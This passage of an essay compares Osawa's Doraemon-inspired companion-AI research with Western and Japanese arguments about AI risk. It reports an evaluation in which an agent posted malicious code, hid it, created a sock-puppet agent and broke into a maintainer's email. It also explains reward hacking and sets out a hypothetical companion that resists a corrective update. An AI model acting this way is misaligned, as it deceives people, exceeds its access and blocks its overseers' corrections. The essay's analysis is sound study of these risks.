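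The manga deals with dependence directly. In a 1974 chapter, Doraemon must return to the future and worries about leaving Nobita. To show that Doraemon can leave without worrying, Nobita fights the neighbourhood bully alone and keeps getting up until the bully gives in. Holding a real companion AI to this standard would be demanding, because its makers would have to ask how well people cope without it as well as how fond of it they are.

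### Would a robot bring people together?

A companion could also reduce human contact without anybody becoming addicted to it. Osawa hopes a machine will take over from the grandchild who teaches the grandparents to use a smartphone. That would help people who have nobody to ask, but it would give other families one less reason to spend time together.

A robot could also be designed to give people more reasons to meet. Hirotaka Osawa, the Keio researcher with the same surname, calls such robots "catalytic agents" because their presence livens up the group around them. Keio University's *想像力 ヒューマンエージェントインタラクションとSF* (2025) describes one that he used at a primary school in Tsukuba. Children typed in the title and a short introduction of a book they wanted to recommend, and the robot presented it aloud with movements and facial expressions. They particularly liked choosing the expressions. Hirotaka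 Osawa was pleased to see that older pupils, without being asked, taught younger ones how to make the introductions and use the system. He is also developing a system in which children learn by teaching the agent, and thinks the agent should be slightly less clever than they are.

The school example is encouraging, but the robot had advantages that a private Doraemon in a bedroom would lack. It belonged to a group, other children were already present, and it presented what the children had written. A household companion would need some other way to turn its owner's attention towards other people.

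Masahiko Osawa's closest answer is the hope that people will find happiness in making Doraemon together, which is about building the robot rather than living with it. Osawa told Keio University that they also run a group that children can join. This could bring many people together before 2044, but it helps only those who take part, and most owners of a finished product would not have helped build it.

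### Selling a friend

Osawa wants HAI to become an industry. In the announcement with artience, Osawa says they want Doraemon to be born into a peaceful world where people are happy, and the technology developed along the way to spread throughout the world. That would be difficult without companies, which could reach far more people by selling the technology than a laboratory can. The joint research builds on artience's business in sensors and data analysis, and the company's president wants AI to be something that "can feel the heart" rather than just a tool. The announcement doesn't cover who would control the data from such a companion, or what would stop a company from exploiting its customers' affection.

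Some companies already exploit it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye to one of six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app replied with an emotionally manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. The researchers then tested such messages in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Some of the messages led people to write up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

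One of the six apps, Flourish, showed no sign of this manipulation, so developers can choose to build a companion app without it. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using an app, which gives companies some reason to avoid such tactics. But a company that needs good usage figures this quarter may not care much about losing users next year.

Companies can also cause harm by going out of business. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to their children. Osawa's group has proposed that a robot's "soul" should visibly leave its body before it stops moving. That might make an ordinary shutdown less upsetting, but if the company closed, a child would still lose the robot for good unless it could work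 without the company.

Defining success by acceptance gives a company no reason to prevent any of this. A customer who feels too guilty to say goodbye may accept the robot as a friend just as sincerely as a customer it has helped to make other friends. To tell the two apart, developers would have to look at the rest of the customer's life, including how often they see other people and whether they can comfortably go a week without the robot.

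## How does Osawa's view compare with Western warnings about AI?

Osawa wants to know what makes people accept an AI as a friend. The best-known Western warnings are about what goals an advanced AI would have and whether people could stop it if those goals were wrong. Osawa's known interviews don't discuss those warnings, so this section compares two ways of thinking about AI without treating him as an opponent of the warnings.

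### The loss-of-control argument

In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, hosted three evenings of lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano. Christiano was a leading developer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

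The argument starts with a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that score well. Raters can't mark down mistakes they don't notice, so an answer with a hidden mistake scores as well as a correct one. They may also rate a false answer that pleases them above a true one they don't want to hear. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton and Christiano consider the method a temporary fix, because the AI learns to get a high score rather than to help.

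Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this. Hinton said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things. A system might understand exactly what its developers meant and still pursue whatever had earned it high scores. If it could also plan ahead, it would have a reason to resist correction, even without a survival instinct or any dislike of people, because a corrected version would stop pursuing its present aim. Developers might also miss the problem, because they would be supervising something cleverer than themselves. Hinton compared this to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

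Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while trying to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for the change. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

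This is good evidence that an AI can treat a human objection as an obstacle and deceive people to get round it, but it isn't evidence that the agent had any ambition beyond the challenge. A takeover would also require far more planning and power. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate for the next year. He told the audience that the risk over three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Both figures are personal judgements, with no past takeovers to check them against.

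### Western disagreement

Many Western writers reject this argument. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He had argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that it doesn't give a system any particular goal, such as power. Hinton starts from nearly the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. If intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, people can't assume that those goals include either power or what is good for people. The disagreement is about whether a system with an ordinary goal would find power useful for reaching it. The agent in Christiano's example apparently aimed only to finish its challenge, but it still found someone else's email account useful for doing so.

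Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to seeing AI as a separate being, which they think both utopians and pessimists do. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society. Their objection would apply to Osawa's Doraemon as well as to the AI takeover Christiano warns about, because Osawa also wants people to see the machine as somebody.

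Other critics suspect the motives behind the warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. The technology critic Paris Marx similarly thinks that such stories advertise AI products and distract from ordinary harms, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Wennerberg disagrees with Marx about motives and believes that the safety researchers are sincere. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives. This is some evidence of sincerity, because the accusation is unlikely to have been meant as advertising for either company. Franzen still worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other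 people.

Osawa's concern for people whom technology leaves behind is closer in subject to the critics' concern with present harms, but it doesn't mean he dismisses other problems.

### Four Japanese views

Japanese researchers disagree with each other too. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who worked with Osawa on brain-like AI, takes the risk of extinction seriously. In the 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he compared humanity's situation to people in a small room full of bombs. He said ten people might watch and trust one another, but nobody could trust ten billion people who each had the power to destroy everyone. He thought new weapons would sometimes get ahead of the defences against them, and that AI could speed up their development. He said it was not at all too early to work on AI safety.

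Yet Yamakawa also hoped to live alongside superintelligence. He expected an AI modelled on the brain to be relatively easy to communicate with, even if it became cleverer than people. He imagined a society of enhanced humans and public AIs that no human could fully understand, although humans would still control its basic direction. It is hard to see how they could if Hinton is right about the five-year-old. Yamakawa also said, as a very personal view, that people might one day care more about the survival of intelligence than about that of the human race. Someone with that view might accept an outcome that Christiano would call a catastrophe.

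Yamakawa has also listed reasons why Japan plays little part in discussions of extinction risk. Some are practical, such as the language barrier and a lack of awareness of how soon AGI might arrive. Others concern institutions, where people avoid dissent by anticipating what their superiors want. He also says that a culture of coexistence with AI, shaped by polytheism and anime featuring friendly AI, leads people to underestimate the danger. In 2017 he named Astro Boy and Doraemon as robots that Japanese stories show living in the same world as people. If he is right, Doraemon, which inspired Osawa's research, may also have made Japan less alert to the risks of AGI.

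Satoshi Kurihara (栗原), a professor at Keio University, wants people to live with autonomous AI but stresses that it is difficult to control. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, he distinguishes AI that works as a tool from autonomous AI, which has a goal and chooses or learns ways to achieve it. He considers autonomy essential for an AI that lives with people, because it must deal with situations its designers didn't foresee. He warns that such an AI must never rewrite its own goals. That rule wouldn't be enough for Christiano, who worries that training may give the system the wrong goal. A system that never changed its goals would then keep the wrong one unless people could change it.

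Kurihara proposes having AI monitor AI as a safeguard. He points out that no engineer understands every line of a modern operating system, and that AI will be more complicated still. He regrets that this leaves people less and less room to intervene. But monitoring by AI may just move the problem, since somebody has to make sure the monitor is trustworthy. Programs that each follow their rules can also cause a disaster together. Kurihara's example is a flash crash, in which one trading program sells shares, others react to the falling price by selling too, and the market collapses.

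He also gives a reason to be careful with Osawa's method. People see a Roomba vacuum cleaner or Sony's AIBO as conscious, although he classes both as tools. Once they believe a machine has a will of its own, they imagine that it might hurt them. For some people, then, sensing a mind in a robot may make the robot harder to approach.

The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem programme (HITE), funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), is more relaxed about sharing decisions with machines. Its director, Jiro Kokuryo, explains in JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem* that its key idea is *najimi*, roughly the way people and things grow used to each other and fit together. He wants people and machines to evolve together rather than as master and servant or as opponents. Instead of choosing between "humans must decide" and "leave it to the machine", he would like to think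 of a human and a machine as a single new actor.

For Christiano, however, the important question is who prevails when the human half of that actor wants to stop and the machine half doesn't. Kokuryo accepts that living well together will take rules for developing and using machines. Some of his colleagues are warier. In the same publication, the legal philosopher Makoto Usami calls it a kind of dystopia when people in a democracy see no reason to vote because AI could decide for them. The physician Seiji Bito compares trust to being slightly drunk, saying that people need a little of it to make decisions at all, but not so much that they depend entirely on one thing.

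Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, comes closest to Osawa's language. In his book *AI親友論*, he argues for thinking of AI as a close friend. He is also known for the idea that whoever acts is always a "we", because nobody can do anything without the support of other people and things. Deguchi asks how people ought to regard AI, whereas Osawa's definition depends on how they actually regard it.

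The Osawa who has spoken publicly about alignment is Hirotaka Osawa, the researcher at Keio, not Masahiko. The German Institute for Japanese Studies' *Report on the Workshop Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation* includes Hirotaka's 2023 talk on science fiction and the alignment problem.

### Does Japanese culture favour AI companions?

Yamakawa's cultural explanation assumes that Japanese people are readier than others to see AI as a companion. Researchers often trace this readiness to Shinto and Buddhist traditions in which objects can have spirits, as *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* notes. But the evidence that Japanese people like robots more than others do is weak.

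In 2006, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries, about half of them recruited through online communities for AIBO fans. Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared staff at an American and a Japanese university, using a test that measures how quickly people associate words and pictures. Both groups associated pleasant things more easily with humans than with robots, although the Japanese had much more experience of robots. In a later Dutch–Japanese study, *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, the Japanese participants were more positive on a questionnaire, but an association test showed no such difference.

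Chatbots may be different. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports on research by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine. In their second study, they asked 360 Americans, 310 Japanese and 314 Chinese adults how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Americans strongly preferred the humans. The gap was smaller among the Japanese, partly because they were more inclined to attribute human qualities to technology.

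The participants also read a conversation that left one speaker feeling emotionally close to the other, whom the researchers described as either a chatbot or a person. Here the Japanese participants were no more tolerant of the chatbot than the Americans were. In both countries, people approved of the friendship less and found it more unnerving when it was with a chatbot. The Chinese participants had the most favourable attitudes overall, so the explanation for the results probably isn't peculiar to Japan. All the conversations were hypothetical, and people can be wrong about what they would enjoy.

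The strongest evidence of a Japanese difference comes from behaviour. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play one of two games for money and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player can then share, giving both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each can gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates. The researchers told each participant whether the other player was a person or an AI. These are the shares who cooperated:

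| Role | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | US, with a person | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Americans and Japanese differed most as second players in the Trust game, when they already knew that their partner had trusted them. Most Americans took the money when the partner was an AI, while most Japanese shared. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 for Americans. LMU's summary, *Philosophy*, suggests that guilt explains the behaviour, but the paper only shows that the two are correlated.

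Japanese participants shared somewhat less with the AI than with humans, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so the result doesn't prove that Japanese people treat AI and humans alike. The comparison between the two countries is firmer for the Trust game but inconclusive for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Karpus and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies which suggests that people in Japan and Korea have more contact with robots than Westerners do but view them less favorably, perhaps because they know what robots can't do.

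These findings fit together if treating a machine decently is different from liking or trusting it. First players in the two countries trusted the AI about equally often, so the Japanese second players' fairness didn't come with unusual trust in machines. None of these studies covered loss of control, so Yamakawa may still be right that friendly robots in anime make people in Japan less worried about it, but he would need different evidence.

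### A companion that everyone likes

How people relate to an AI is a separate question from what its goals are, and one could be good while the other is bad. Osawa has not discussed an example like the one below, and the conclusions drawn from it are not Osawa's.

Suppose a company makes a companion for Haruko, who is 78, lives alone and is recovering from a fall. She rates it from 0 to 10 every evening, and the company trains it to get high ratings. Her physiotherapist has given her exercises that hurt. When she wants to skip them, the companion can kindly tell her to rest, which gets an average rating of 9, or coax her into exercising, which gets a 6. Training therefore favours telling her to rest. Haruko says the companion understands her, and her daughter and neighbours agree that it cares. It is doing well by the test of social recognition, but Haruko is gradually losing the ability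 to walk.

The company then notices the problem and plans an update that will make the companion insist on the exercises. If the companion has been trained only to please her this evening, it has no particular reason to resist. But suppose the company rewarded it for its total ratings over a year. Without the update it can expect 9 × 365 = 3,285 points, and with the update 6 × 365 = 2,190. A companion that pursued this total and could work out the consequences would gain 1,095 points by preventing the update. It could truthfully tell Haruko that the company was about to change her friend's personality. She would probably complain, and her daughter might help her, so the companion would not need to invent a supporter as the agent in Christiano's example did.

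A real product could turn out better. Haruko might give higher ratings after a month of exercise, when she could walk to the shops again, and a company that asked her then would be rewarding something closer to her welfare. Today's systems might also learn to flatter her without ever planning to resist an update. But her acceptance of the companion can't show whether it aims at her welfare or her approval, because both aims produce the same behavior whenever the kind response is also the one she likes. Developers would have to test it when the two responses differ, such as when Haruko wants to skip her exercises.

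Better mind-reading wouldn't ensure that a companion acts for Haruko's good either. If it could tell that she was secretly afraid of falling again, it might reassure her and help her to practise, or it might use the fear as an excuse for her to rest. The model of others that Osawa's laboratory is developing would help with both responses. Iida and Osawa's condition that friends must regard *each other* as friends comes closer to what is needed, provided that the machine's regard for Haruko includes wanting her to be well.

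So the two views are compatible. They would conflict if developers took people's affection for an AI as proof that its aims were good, or trained the AI to win that affection.

### What the companion view adds

People who worry about loss of control mostly ask whether humans would be able to switch an AI off. Haruko's companion has a working switch, but she doesn't want to use it. To predict whether people will correct a machine, researchers need to know how people come to see a mind in it and how they feel when it stops. HAI already studies both. Japanese participants felt guilty about exploiting an AI, which hints that some people might find it hard to switch one off, although taking points from a stranger in a game is very different from switching off a friend.

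The companion view is also more concerned with where good aims come from. The usual definition of alignment assumes that developers and users already know what they want. But Haruko wants both to rest this evening and to walk to the shops in spring. Bito sees something similar in hospitals, where patients who have been through a treatment a few times have changed since they first agreed to it. A companion would have to keep learning what Haruko wants, and Osawa at least treats this as a problem to work on in his research on mutual adaptation.

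Adaptation can go wrong as well. Haruko might get so used to resting that she stops wanting to go out, and then the companion's advice would match her wishes exactly. Somebody outside the relationship, such as the physiotherapist, would have to keep checking how she was. Kurihara similarly worries that AI supporting creative work could gradually bias how a person creates without them noticing.

Control would not be enough to protect Haruko either. Suppose the company succeeds in installing its update, and the companion then does whatever the company tells it. If the company later decides that customers who stay at home are more profitable, it can tell the companion to make her feel guilty about going out.
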